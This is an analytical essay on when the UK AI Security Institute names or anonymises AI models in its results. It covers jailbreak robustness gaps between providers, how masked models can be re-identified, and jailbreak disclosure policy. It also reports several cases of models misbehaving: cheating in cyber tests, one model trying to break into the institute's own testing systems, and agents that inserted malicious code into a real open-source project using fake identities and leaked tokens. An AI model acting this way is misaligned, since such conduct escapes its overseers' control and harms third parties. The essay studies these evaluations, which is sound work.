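The UK government gave the figure a more definite meaning in its press release. It said the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had increased from minutes to several hours "between model generations", and called this "a roughly 40-fold improvement". "Generations" usually means successive versions of a product or the whole industry's models at different times, so the phrase suggests that one developer improved its own product or that safeguards improved in general.

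AISI's published account doesn't establish either. The government's wording could be accurate if one developer made both systems, and officials may know that it did, but readers can't check. The press release also doesn't mention that the comparison covers only two systems. It acknowledges that every tested system remains vulnerable and that protection varies across companies, but it offers the 40-fold figure as an example of the "huge strides" being made.

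The AI Security Institute was more careful in its own announcement. It described an increase "between two models released only six months apart" and added, "This progress is not universal." But it labelled the chart "+40x over 6 months", which is true of the release dates but encourages readers to see a trend.

News reports then moved further from the original. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* said the time had risen "across multiple model generations", and UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) described an increase from minutes "in previous tests" to several hours. Readers couldn't tell from either phrase that AISI had compared only two systems. If AISI had named them, journalists could have seen at once whether they were an old and a new product from one company or products from two competitors.

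### The provider that readers cannot identify

AISI did publish evidence against the idea of general progress. It made three more comparisons, again using the time experts needed to develop a universal jailbreak. The time for the better-protected provider in the first row comes from Davies.

| What differs | Weaker protection | Stronger protection |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (two recent systems, biological requests) | 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
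| Type of request (the same system) | 10 minutes for other harmful requests | 5 hours for biological requests |
| Access | 20 minutes for an open-weight model | 5 hours for a well-defended closed model |

AISI labels all three gaps "+10x", although by these times the second is 30-fold and the third 15-fold. In the second row, a system that took an expert 5 hours to break on biology took only 10 minutes on other harmful requests, the same time as Model A on biology. Davies said this is why a model can look robust in its developer's safety report while people online are already posting examples of it producing toxic text.

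The first row is the most troubling for customers. The less protected of the two providers had released a frontier model whose safeguards against biological requests an expert could break in half an hour, while a competitor's model took about ten times as long. AISI wrote that some very recent systems could be broken with "basic and widely accessible jailbreaks". It attributed such differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences and which systems they chose to give the most advanced ones, but it identifies the companies only as Provider 1 and Provider 2.

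Readers also cannot work out whose safeguards are weak from what they already know about the models' general ability. AISI measured robustness in a public competition it ran with Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and compared it with general ability, measured by scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. R² was 0.097, meaning that a straight-line relationship with ability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness. More capable models were slightly more robust on average, but a buyer would learn very little about a model's safeguards from its GPQA score.

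Some of the remaining 90% may come from the choice of attacks or from chance, so it doesn't measure corporate effort. The competition also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how long an expert needs to find one. AISI's explanation that investment matters most rests more on its experience of testing the models and working with their developers than on the competition. But if it is right, the developer's name is among the most useful things a reader could know about a system's safeguards.

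AISI was also less strict about names when it had something good to report. Despite its rule against labelling models and companies in its results, it cited two companies' methods as examples of the measures behind recent progress. These were OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which trains models to reason about safety rules, and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate systems that screen for harmful exchanges. AISI did not name the companies whose systems fell to basic attacks, so the report associates two companies with better safeguards but does not identify the weakly protected provider, the one that customers most need to know about.

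### Would the name help an attacker?

There is a serious security argument for leaving out the models' names. Someone who wants help with a biological attack needs only one capable model that will provide it, and they would know where to start if a government publication named the model with the weakest safeguards. AISI didn't give this reason for leaving out names in the Trends Report, but it did say that it withheld details of its methods for high-risk tests to prevent misuse. Withholding names for security would extend that reasoning.

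How much an attacker would gain from knowing the weak model's name depends on how hard the model is to find without it. Suppose an expert can break only one of four capable models in 30 minutes and doesn't know which. The expert can spend 30 minutes on each in turn, and will break the weak one after 75 minutes on average. Not knowing the name therefore adds 45 minutes on average and 90 at most, which is a small obstacle for anyone planning a serious attack.

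Less skilled attackers gain more from knowing a model's name. They take longer on each attempt and may not be able to tell a strong defence from their own mistakes. Trying several models is also risky, because some developers look for malicious users and ban them. One example of such attackers is the terrorist group Boko Haram, which reportedly trains its members in jailbreaking, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026).

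However, attackers can now get much of this information elsewhere. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a safety non-profit that Gleave leads, published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which reported the cost of reliably jailbreaking four named models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300.

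Gray Swan, AISI's competition partner, also publishes results under each model's name in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which covers 54 models in its tests of safeguards against biological misuse. In the tracker's chemical tests, Gray Swan put the chance of breaking a model's safeguards within one attempt at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced another index on 1 December 2026, based partly on whether models keep refusing under common attack techniques.

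In 2026, these rankings weaken the security case for masking model names more than they would have when AISI published the Trends Report. AISI's results still add information, because AISI sometimes has access to safeguard details that outsiders lack. The rankings also don't settle how strong any model's safeguards are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose safeguards held in FAR.AI's test. AISI may well find a weakness in a model that everyone else considers strong, and then the name would be new information for attackers as well as customers.

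### Fixing first and naming later

In software security, researchers have long dealt with this problem by reporting a flaw privately and giving the company a limited period to fix it before the details are published. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the same for AI. They accept that publishing a powerful jailbreak before it is fixed is dangerous, but they object to agreements that silence researchers even afterwards. Anthropic's programme for rewarding people who report jailbreaks, for instance, forbids them to disclose even fixed flaws without the company's consent. They argue that such terms protect companies' reputations more than the public. Their criticism concerns developers' reward programmes, and the terms of AISI's agreements may be different.

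Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, said reward programmes could help in the way vulnerability disclosure helps to secure ordinary software. The comparison is imperfect because software companies have to name the affected product so that customers can install the update, whereas the developer of a closed AI model can usually fix it for everyone at once. Customers of a closed model still need its name to decide whether to trust it, which is less urgent but important.

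AISI has already worked on flaws that could be made public in this way. Davies said that his team had found, reported and helped fix attacks while working with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers. He named the products on stage but did not give the techniques. OpenAI says that for GPT-5.6 it reproduces reported jailbreaks, works to mitigate them and then tests again. If a fix has worked, an attacker gains little from learning which model once had the flaw.

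Model A looks like a good candidate for naming on these grounds. AISI tested it six months before Model B, so its developer had at least that long to respond before the Trends Report came out. The vulnerability was already public when AISI tested the model, so attackers had access to the technique, and an expert could check in 10 minutes whether it worked. Naming Model B would have carried even less risk, since attackers would mainly have learned that an attack was likely to take a long day. AISI does not say whether either developer fixed the weakness.

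AISI could also report how serious a weakness is without revealing how to exploit it. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on the one used for software flaws. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the rating takes account of how much ability an attack unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. With such a rating beside a model's name, customers would know how worried to be.

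### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed

The case for withholding names is much stronger when a new attack still works. If AISI found the attack through access that outsiders don't have, others may not know it exists, and even saying that a particular model is vulnerable would encourage people to look for it. Attacks that work on several companies' models are harder still to handle, because one company may fix its model while the others remain exposed. In such cases, AISI should withhold the names at least until the developers have had a fair chance to act.

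It is harder to decide when to name a provider whose safeguards are weak in general, because there may be no single flaw to fix and so no obvious date when naming becomes safe. Google takes roughly this view of jailbreaks, saying that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. They also give an example of a company under no pressure to respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

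A deadline would work better than waiting for a fix that may never come. AISI could tell a provider that it will publish the provider's name and a general rating after some months, and extend the deadline if a fix is under way. Naming a provider that had done nothing by then would carry some risk. But its model would be open to attack whether or not AISI published, and publishing would at least let businesses using the model add their own protections or switch to another.

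Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, cannot repair the copies other people hold, so AISI cannot wait for a fix before naming these models. AISI also says that basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's training to refuse. Attackers already know that open-weight models are easy to strip of their safeguards, so naming one that took 20 minutes to break gives them little. The case for permanent secrecy is stronger when a developer has tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, an approach for which AISI saw early promise. If AISI found that the knowledge was there anyway, attackers would learn something new from the name, and nobody could recall the model.

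## How readers can work out which models were tested

Readers can sometimes identify an unnamed model from other details that AISI often publishes, such as when the model came out or whether anyone can download it. Privacy researchers call this re-identification.

### Narrowing down the candidates

The reader starts by listing every model that could have produced the result, then uses each published detail to remove the ones that don't fit. The models left over are the anonymity set. If only one is left, the reader has identified it.

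The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed how few details it can take to identify someone. An agency in Massachusetts had shared state employees' hospital records without names, but with each patient's date of birth, sex and postcode. Sweeney bought the voter list for the city of Cambridge, which gave the same details with names, and looked up the state's governor, William Weld. Six voters had his date of birth, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his postcode.

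In 2002 Sweeney proposed a standard called k-anonymity. A dataset meets it if every record has the same identifying details as at least k − 1 others, so a reader has at least k candidates. If nothing favours one candidate over another, a guess has at most a 1 in k chance of being right.

Suppose there are three AI developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar. An unlabelled chart shows a closed model setting a new record of 50% in 2024, the third record that year. Cedar's models are all open-weight, so readers can rule out Cedar.

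| Clue | Models that still fit | k |
|---|---|---|
| None | Alder 1, Birch 1, Cedar 1, Alder 2, Birch 2, Cedar 2 | 6 |
| Released in 2024 | Alder 1, Birch 1, Cedar 1, Alder 2 | 4 |
| Third record of the year, so at least two models came out before it | Cedar 1, Alder 2 | 2 |
| Closed model | Alder 2 | 1 |

Together, these clues leave only Alder 2, though none would identify the model by itself. Another publication can make this process of elimination unnecessary. For example, the reader could have skipped it if Alder had advertised a score of 50% on the same test.

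Readers can also use the anonymity set to identify the company before they can identify the model. If the clues had narrowed the set to Alder 1 and Alder 2, the reader would have known that Alder made the model, but not which of the two it was. That may be enough for someone who wants to question the developer.

### Release dates in the Trends Report

The Trends Report mostly dates models by their first release, so a rise in a line showing the best result so far usually falls on a launch date that readers can look up. Some charts also have separate symbols for open-weight models and for reasoning models, which work through problems step by step. AISI could have made the dates less precise, but the charts would then have shown less clearly when AI improved.

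In the report, AISI says a model first completed an expert-level cyber task in the second quarter of 2025, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* adds that no model could do so before April 2025. OpenAI released GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini that April, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and the finished product in June, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is too early to be that model if AISI counted the experimental version as the first release.

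The dates narrow the search a great deal, but they leave at least five candidates from two companies. The mention of April may point to OpenAI's models, or AISI may have named it only as the first month of the quarter. The Trends Report doesn't list the 30 or more systems that AISI had tested, so the right model may not be among these five.

Model A and Model B, the systems in the 40-fold safeguards comparison, are harder to identify. AISI gives only the six-month gap between them and the period, 2024 to 2025, so any two leading systems from that period with the same gap could fit. ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 are candidates for Model B because Davies's team worked on both, but AISI tested many systems, so this doesn't show that either one produced the result.

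### The persuasion models

Readers hardly need to guess which models are in the persuasion charts, because the Trends Report cites the study behind them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) names all 19 language models it tested. Almost 77,000 British adults each discussed political issues with one of these models. The study went online in July 2025, five months before the Trends Report. Several of the researchers work at AISI, including Kobi Hackenburg, one of the two lead authors.

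One chart in the Trends Report shows how the accuracy of three closed models changed when researchers told them to argue with facts and evidence. According to AISI's caption, accuracy fell more in the two most persuasive models, A and C, than in Model B. The study has a chart with nearly the same caption, but with the models' names. The two most persuasive models are GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, so Model B is the third model in the chart, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

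To tell A from C, readers can compare the experiments in which each appears. AISI's chart covers two of the study's experiments, and Model A appears in both while Model C appears in only one. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4.5 in both experiments but the March version of GPT-4o in only one. Model A is therefore probably GPT-4.5, as long as AISI used its letters consistently within the chart.

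| Label in the Trends Report | Model in the study | How certain |
|---|---|---|
| Closed Model A | GPT-4.5 | Probable |
| Closed Model B | GPT-4o, August 2024 version | Clear from the two captions |
| Closed Model C | GPT-4o, March 2025 version | Probable |
| Open-source models A and B | Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 405B | The pair is clear, but not which is which |

Another chart plots the models by how much computing power their developers used to train them. For closed models, AISI used public estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the study lists the same estimates next to the models' names. Readers can therefore use the chart's horizontal axis to identify the closed models. Grok-3-beta, from Elon Musk's company xAI, has the highest estimate, at about 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations, so it should be the point furthest to the right.

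The names also show that OpenAI made all three closed models and that two are versions of the same product, which a reader could not tell from the labels A, B and C. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the March version of GPT-4o was 3.5 percentage points more persuasive than the August version, and that the share of its claims rated accurate was about 12.5 points lower. A reader who knows the names can attribute these differences to changes OpenAI made to one of its main products.

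As with the charts based on outside data, the models AISI identified only by letter were named publicly elsewhere. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* named GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and Grok-3-beta in its notes for editors, and Hackenburg and colleagues also published the study in the journal *Science*.

### Self-replication and the hacking competition

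The companion paper on self-replication is less helpful. AISI based the Trends Report's chart of the five best models, A to E, on RepliBench, its set of tests for self-replication skills. The RepliBench paper, from April 2025, named Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the best of the five models tested. But the chart shows results from the third quarter of 2025, after developers had released newer models, so the five models in the paper are candidates for A to E but may not be the same ones.

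In March and April 2025, AISI ran a competition with Gray Swan in which almost 2,000 people tried to make AI agents break their own rules. The organisers gave the 22 underlying models code names, mostly from stars, so that participants did not know which model they were attacking. In May, Gray Swan (2025) published the results and identified the models behind 15 of the code names. "Polaris", the most robust, was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its thinking mode, with successful attacks in 1.47% of chats. "Capella", the least robust, was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, at 6.49%.

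The other seven models stayed anonymous at their developers' request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper Gray Swan and AISI wrote about the competition, lists eight developers whose models took part. The 15 named models come from six of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Cohere and Mistral. The other two developers, Google DeepMind and Amazon, must therefore each have made at least one of the seven anonymous models.

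Attack success rates on the seven hidden models ranged from 2.99% to 4.64% of chats. Since none of the named models came from Google DeepMind or Amazon, all of these two companies' models in the competition must fall within that range. Readers therefore know roughly how well the models did without knowing their code names. This is a weakness of k-anonymity, since a set of seven candidates gives little protection if all seven have similar results.

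Readers can't narrow down the hidden models much further. The paper says that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not in the competition, which rules out one obvious candidate from Google. But some of the 22 models were not yet public, so a list of released products could omit the right one. The other hidden models could also come from any of the eight developers, because a company with a named model may have had a hidden one too.

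AISI's chart of Providers A to F, which compares robustness in this competition with GPQA scores, is easier to decode. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* has what appears to be an earlier version of this chart and discusses individual models by name. Developers also often publish their models' GPQA scores. A reader could probably use both sources to match many of the points to models, and so identify the providers.

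### When later publications fill in the names

An unnamed model can become easier to identify if AISI later publishes similar results with names. The Trends Report dates the first scores above 20% on the easiest cyber tasks to the last quarter of 2022. AISI's April 2026 chart of cyber scores begins in November 2022 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the older models on it had ten attempts at each task, as in the Trends Report. GPT-3.5 Turbo is therefore very likely one of the models behind the Trends Report's finding.

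The identification isn't certain, because AISI hasn't said that the two charts use the same tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, used only 70 of AISI's 96 cyber tasks so that the results could be compared with older ones. The full set has evidently changed over time, so a model's score could differ between charts for that reason alone.

The same method can't identify the first model to complete an expert-level task, because the April 2026 post's separate chart for expert tasks starts with models from August 2025, just after the period in question. AISI also let those models process up to 50 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt, 20 times the limit for the easier tasks, so even a model on both charts could have quite different scores.

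AISI's chart of task lengths from May 2026 is also hard to match to the older one, because it uses a stricter 80% standard. AISI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task length of 16 minutes, but readers can't convert that into a figure at the older 50% standard. The models probably rank in a similar order on both charts.

System cards, the reports that developers publish on their own models, could also reveal names. If a developer writes that AISI tested a model, that model becomes a stronger candidate for any unnamed result from the same period. Linking it to a particular result would require a matching detail, such as a universal jailbreak that took an expert just over seven hours to develop. A developer has much more reason to publish a detail that makes its safeguards look strong than to admit that an expert broke them in ten minutes. System cards are therefore more likely to reveal who made Model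 B than who made Model A.

### Who can identify the models

Re-identification takes time and background knowledge. An AI researcher or rival company familiar with the persuasion study can identify the models in AISI's charts within minutes, but a small business choosing a chatbot probably doesn't know the study exists. This masking therefore hides the names mainly from ordinary readers, who depend most on AISI for information about the products they use.

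Withholding the names may still be useful against unskilled attackers, who are unlikely to compare charts. But skilled attackers, who are more dangerous, can identify the models as well as researchers can. In the safeguards results, which carry the greatest security risk, Model A and Model B are well hidden, but Providers A to F probably are not.

Readers who try to identify a model may also get it wrong. If five models fit equally well, a guess has an 80% chance of being wrong, and people may still repeat it as fact. AISI can't easily correct a wrong guess, because each model it rules out leaves fewer candidates, and if only two were left, ruling out one would identify the other.

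A bad result published without a name can leave several companies under suspicion. Naming the model would put the blame on the right one. A wrongly suspected company can deny the rumour, but it can't prove its case without AISI's results. Companies that did well have a reason to come forward, so readers may take silence as a sign of a bad result. That would be unfair to a company that had agreed to keep the tests confidential.

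## When the institute names models and when it does not

AISI names the models in many of its reports. It was doing so by November 2024, six months after it had referred to five models by colour instead of name. The table covers 17 of its main reports on how models performed.

| Date | Subject | Developer | Release status | Named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2024 | Short case studies | Not given | Not given | No |
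| May 2024 | Cyber, science, software tasks, safeguards | "Major labs" | Public | No, colours |
| Nov 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with the US) | Anthropic | Tested before release | Yes |
| Dec 2024 | o1 (with the US) | OpenAI | Tested before release | Yes |
| Nov 2025 | Alignment of three Claude models | Anthropic | Two public, one tested before release | Yes |
| Dec 2025 | Frontier AI Trends Report | Not given | Mixed | No, aggregates and letters |
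| Apr 2026 | Cyber abilities of Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Limited release | Yes |
| Apr 2026 | Sabotage of safety research | Anthropic, OpenAI | Three public, one tested before release | Yes |
| Apr 2026 | Cyber abilities of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Public | Yes |
| Jul 2026 | Cheating in cyber tests | Anthropic, OpenAI | Public or limited release | Yes, except in one case |
| Jul 2026 | Cyber abilities of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Z.ai, DeepSeek | Public | Yes |
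| Jul 2026 | Cyber abilities of Kimi K3 (with the US) | Moonshot AI | Public | Yes |
| Aug 2026 | Security incident in a cyber test | Anthropic, OpenAI, others not given | Not public in the tested form | Two of seven |
| Sep 2026 | Unsanctioned attacks by GPT-6 Astra in simulations | OpenAI | Tested before release | Yes |
| Oct 2026 | Follow-up to the July incident | Anthropic, OpenAI | Not public in the tested form | Yes |
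| Dec 2026 | Cyber abilities of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Public, but tested without safeguards | Yes |
| Dec 2026 | How easily people can monitor AI systems | Anthropic, OpenAI, one not given | Includes pre-release versions | Most, one code name |

The table leaves out AISI's many publications on how to test models. One of these covers a July 2025 exercise with other countries' institutes on testing AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. AISI summarised the exercise as work on methods and did not name a model in the summary.

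### The companies that are missing

Fourteen of the 17 reports name at least one model. Of those 14, nine are mainly about OpenAI's models and eight about Anthropic's, with five counted under both. The other two cover models from three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

None of the 14 reports is mainly about a model from Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, and no title or summary in AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 names one.

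Google's absence is the most surprising. AISI had early access to Gemini 3 and announced a closer partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025, so it has presumably tested some of the company's best models. The absence of Meta and xAI is harder to judge because in January 2026 the government refused to say whether AISI had early access to their latest models.

AISI's researchers and their outside partners have named models from Meta and xAI in the persuasion study and the hacking competition results. But there are no reports on AISI's view of Gemini or Grok as a product, while there are several for Claude and ChatGPT.

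### What readers gain from a name

In the Trends Report, AISI said that it did not want to compare specific models, but four months later it compared four by name. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that, on expert-level cyber tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%. GPT-5.5 also completed the simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 2 of 10 attempts, which only Mythos Preview had done before.

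Because the models are named, readers can see that OpenAI's score rose by 19 percentage points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. A line tracking only the best score so far would have shown just the 71.4%. Readers can't tell whether the 40-fold safeguards result also reflects a change at one developer, because Models A and B may have had different developers.

When AISI names models, readers are also tempted to rank them on tiny differences. GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview by 2.8 points, but AISI had earlier reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview on expert tasks, over four points higher than its score in the comparison with GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview's two scores may come from different sets of tasks. Either way, these results are a poor basis for deciding which model is better at hacking.

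Other researchers can use named results to compare specific models, which they could not do with scores for "Model A" and "Model B". *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview. The paper combines AISI's results with those of its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and concludes that no rival model was as good as Mythos Preview at the time. In AISI's 32-step simulation, for example, Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16.

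Still, a product name may not be precise enough to identify what was tested. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that Mythos Preview had two versions, an early internal checkpoint and a much stronger one from April. The early version was about as good as GPT-5.5 at cyber tasks, so people who relied on tests of it saw little that was special about Mythos Preview. They were right about that version, but Glasswing participants were using the April one.

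In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. Three were Claude models, including a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, and the fourth was GPT-5. AISI could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5. Comparisons among the Claude models are therefore more reliable than comparisons between them and GPT-5. Readers can know this only because AISI named the models and described its access to each.

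### Cheating, and one case without a name

In July 2026 AISI published a study of how often models cheat in its cyber tests. AISI counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule to reach its goal by a shortcut. For instance, models searched the internet for solutions or attacked a computer that was not the target. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models cheated at times without being prompted to.

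Each model had 475 runs. Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in the smallest share of its runs, 7.8% (about 37), and GPT-5.4 in the largest, 14.1% (about 67). This difference would be unlikely to arise by chance if the runs were independent, but runs on the same task may not be. AISI treats the rates as minimums because the AI monitor it used to look for cheating may have missed some attempts.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports no clear relationship between a model's ability and its rate of cheating. AISI inferred that cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains its model. If so, the developer's name is part of the finding, and an average for all five models would have left it out.

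The names also help readers interpret gaps in the evidence. AISI examined models' written reasoning for thoughts about their cheating, but left out GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 because it did not have full access to their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning about the action in question. A reader told only that certain models had no recorded thoughts of cheating might take that as a good sign.

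AISI did not name the model in what it called "a stand-out case". A set-up error had made one cyber test impossible to solve. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert. AISI said the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded if its systems had been less secure.

AISI refers only to "the model tested", so readers cannot be sure that model was one of the five. AISI may have left out the name to be fair, since a single run of a faulty test is weak evidence of how often a model behaves like this, and the name would have ended up in headlines. But it could have addressed that by adding a sentence of caution beside the name. Without the name, the most alarming event in the post casts some suspicion on all five models, including Mythos Preview, which cheated least often.

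### How the July incident looks with and without names

Two weeks later AISI disclosed a much worse incident, and this time it named the models. In late July it had been testing seven models on simulated computer networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

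AISI might have written, in the style of the Trends Report, that frontier AI agents took unsanctioned action in 8% of runs. That would have been accurate but would not have described any of the seven models.

AISI attributed 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a split that Scientific American also reported. That leaves nine of the ten runs for Mythos 5. AISI also gave the total number of runs for both models, so readers can work out the rates:

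| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The pooled rate is an average in which each model counts in proportion to its number of runs:

pooled rate = (43/122 × 21%) + (35/122 × 3%) + (44/122 × 0%) ≈ 8%

The pooled rate therefore depends on how many runs AISI gave each model, as well as on how the models behaved. If AISI had given all seven models the same number of runs, and each model's rate had matched the table, the pooled rate would have been 3.4%. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the rate would have been 21%. A reader who saw the pooled rate rise from one year to the next could not tell whether AI agents were getting worse or AISI had given the worst one a larger share of the runs.

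The rates for individual models also have two problems. First, the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found them. OpenAI (2026) wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had used an access token that another lab's agent had left in public. The table counts such runs as separate events, so it may overstate how often either model would do this alone. Second, some runs had a faulty prompt that led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. If this affected a larger share of Mythos 5's runs, part of the difference between the models comes from the test.

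AISI recorded no incidents for the other five models, but this is limited evidence that they are safe because they had only 44 runs between them, an average of about nine each. A model as prone to this behaviour as Mythos 5 would get through nine independent runs without an incident about 12% of the time (0.79⁹ ≈ 0.12). AISI did not name the five models in its post or give separate figures for them. Naming them would not have proved them safe, but their users would have known that AISI had tested them and, from the number of runs, how limited the testing was.

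AISI hid some people's identities in its technical report on the incident, but not the model's. An extract that Willison (2026) published uses the label PERSON_C for a bystander who warned that the code contained malware, but identifies the AI agent as Mythos 5. OpenAI's own account called its competitor only "another lab", although it linked to AISI's post, which identified the lab as Anthropic.

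*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, October 2026), AISI's follow-up, names eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI. AISI recreated the incident in simulation, resumed the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, and added evidence to the summary that the targets were real people. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, they said it would harm real people. Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 attempts even though the summary contained an explicit instruction not to.

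The seventh model, Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test of its behaviour. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it was too aware of the simulation for them to trust its results. Because the paper names the models, readers can apply these warnings to the right ones. The abstract on AISI's website, though, names only Mythos 5 and refers to "other models across providers", so anyone who reads only the abstract will associate the problem with one product.

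### DERWENT

Unlike AISI's earlier pseudonyms, the code name in the December 2026 report on monitoring hides one model among named competitors. 凤凰网 lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2 among those competitors. Its article also mentions Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but it is not clear that AISI tested that model, so the article does not fill the gap in named reports on Google's models.

The code name Derwent, shared by several English rivers, gives no clue to the developer. The most likely reason for using a code name is that the company had not yet announced the model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the findings came from pre-deployment testing, and a company may have good commercial reasons to keep an unreleased model secret.

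AISI named Mythos 5.2 even though, according to 凤凰网, the version it tested was also a pre-release one. Whether AISI names a model may therefore depend on whether the public knows about it by the time AISI publishes, not on whether it was public when AISI tested it. The timing of AISI's other December report is consistent with this, since AISI published its cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, after OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November.

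If AISI withholds names to keep models secret before launch, that reason no longer applies once they launch. AISI could then reveal in one sentence which product DERWENT was, and readers could connect the existing results to it. AISI could do the same for the five models it identified only by colour in May 2024.

### Looking for a rule

AISI has not explained why it names models in some reports and not others, but its policy may have changed over time. In the table, three of the six reports from 2024 and 2025 name models, compared with all 11 from 2026.

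AISI has become more willing to name models, but not consistently. It was already naming models in 2024, and it published the Trends Report, which left models unnamed, only three weeks after naming three Claude models in its alignment tests. In 2026 it still left some names out of the cheating study, the incident report and the monitoring report.

The two 2024 reports that named models were joint work with the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI. The American side may have preferred to name models, and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 also did so. Such a preference could explain why AISI named models in late 2024 so soon after withholding their names, but not why it now names them in its own reports.

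Release status only partly explains whether AISI names a model. The five models it reported on in May 2024 were public, but it withheld their names. In November 2025 it named a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, though Anthropic had released the finished model that week. AISI also names models that it does not receive early. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes the decision as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. Six weeks later, AISI included Mythos 5.1 among the models it named in the follow-up to the July incident.

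Deciding whether to name models based on the subject of the test would make sense for security, because some results are more useful to criminals than others. The 2026 reports that name models are about cyber abilities or about how models behave and how well people can oversee them. AISI's best-known results on biological safeguards are in the Trends Report, which gives them without naming the models. In October 2026, AISI tested whether AI could rebuild specialised biological tools, and its summary mentioned only "leading coding agents".

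The subject of a test may influence AISI's decision to name a model without settling it. AISI named Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the 2024 report, which covered biology and safeguards as well as cyber security. It did not name the model that gave biased career advice to a teenager, although that finding was of no use to criminals.

Of the possible explanations for when AISI names a model, the seriousness of the incident fits worst. AISI named Mythos 5 after an attack on real people, but did not name the model that tried to get into AISI's own systems. In the cheating study, it named the models when reporting routine rates but withheld the name of the model involved in the most serious event.

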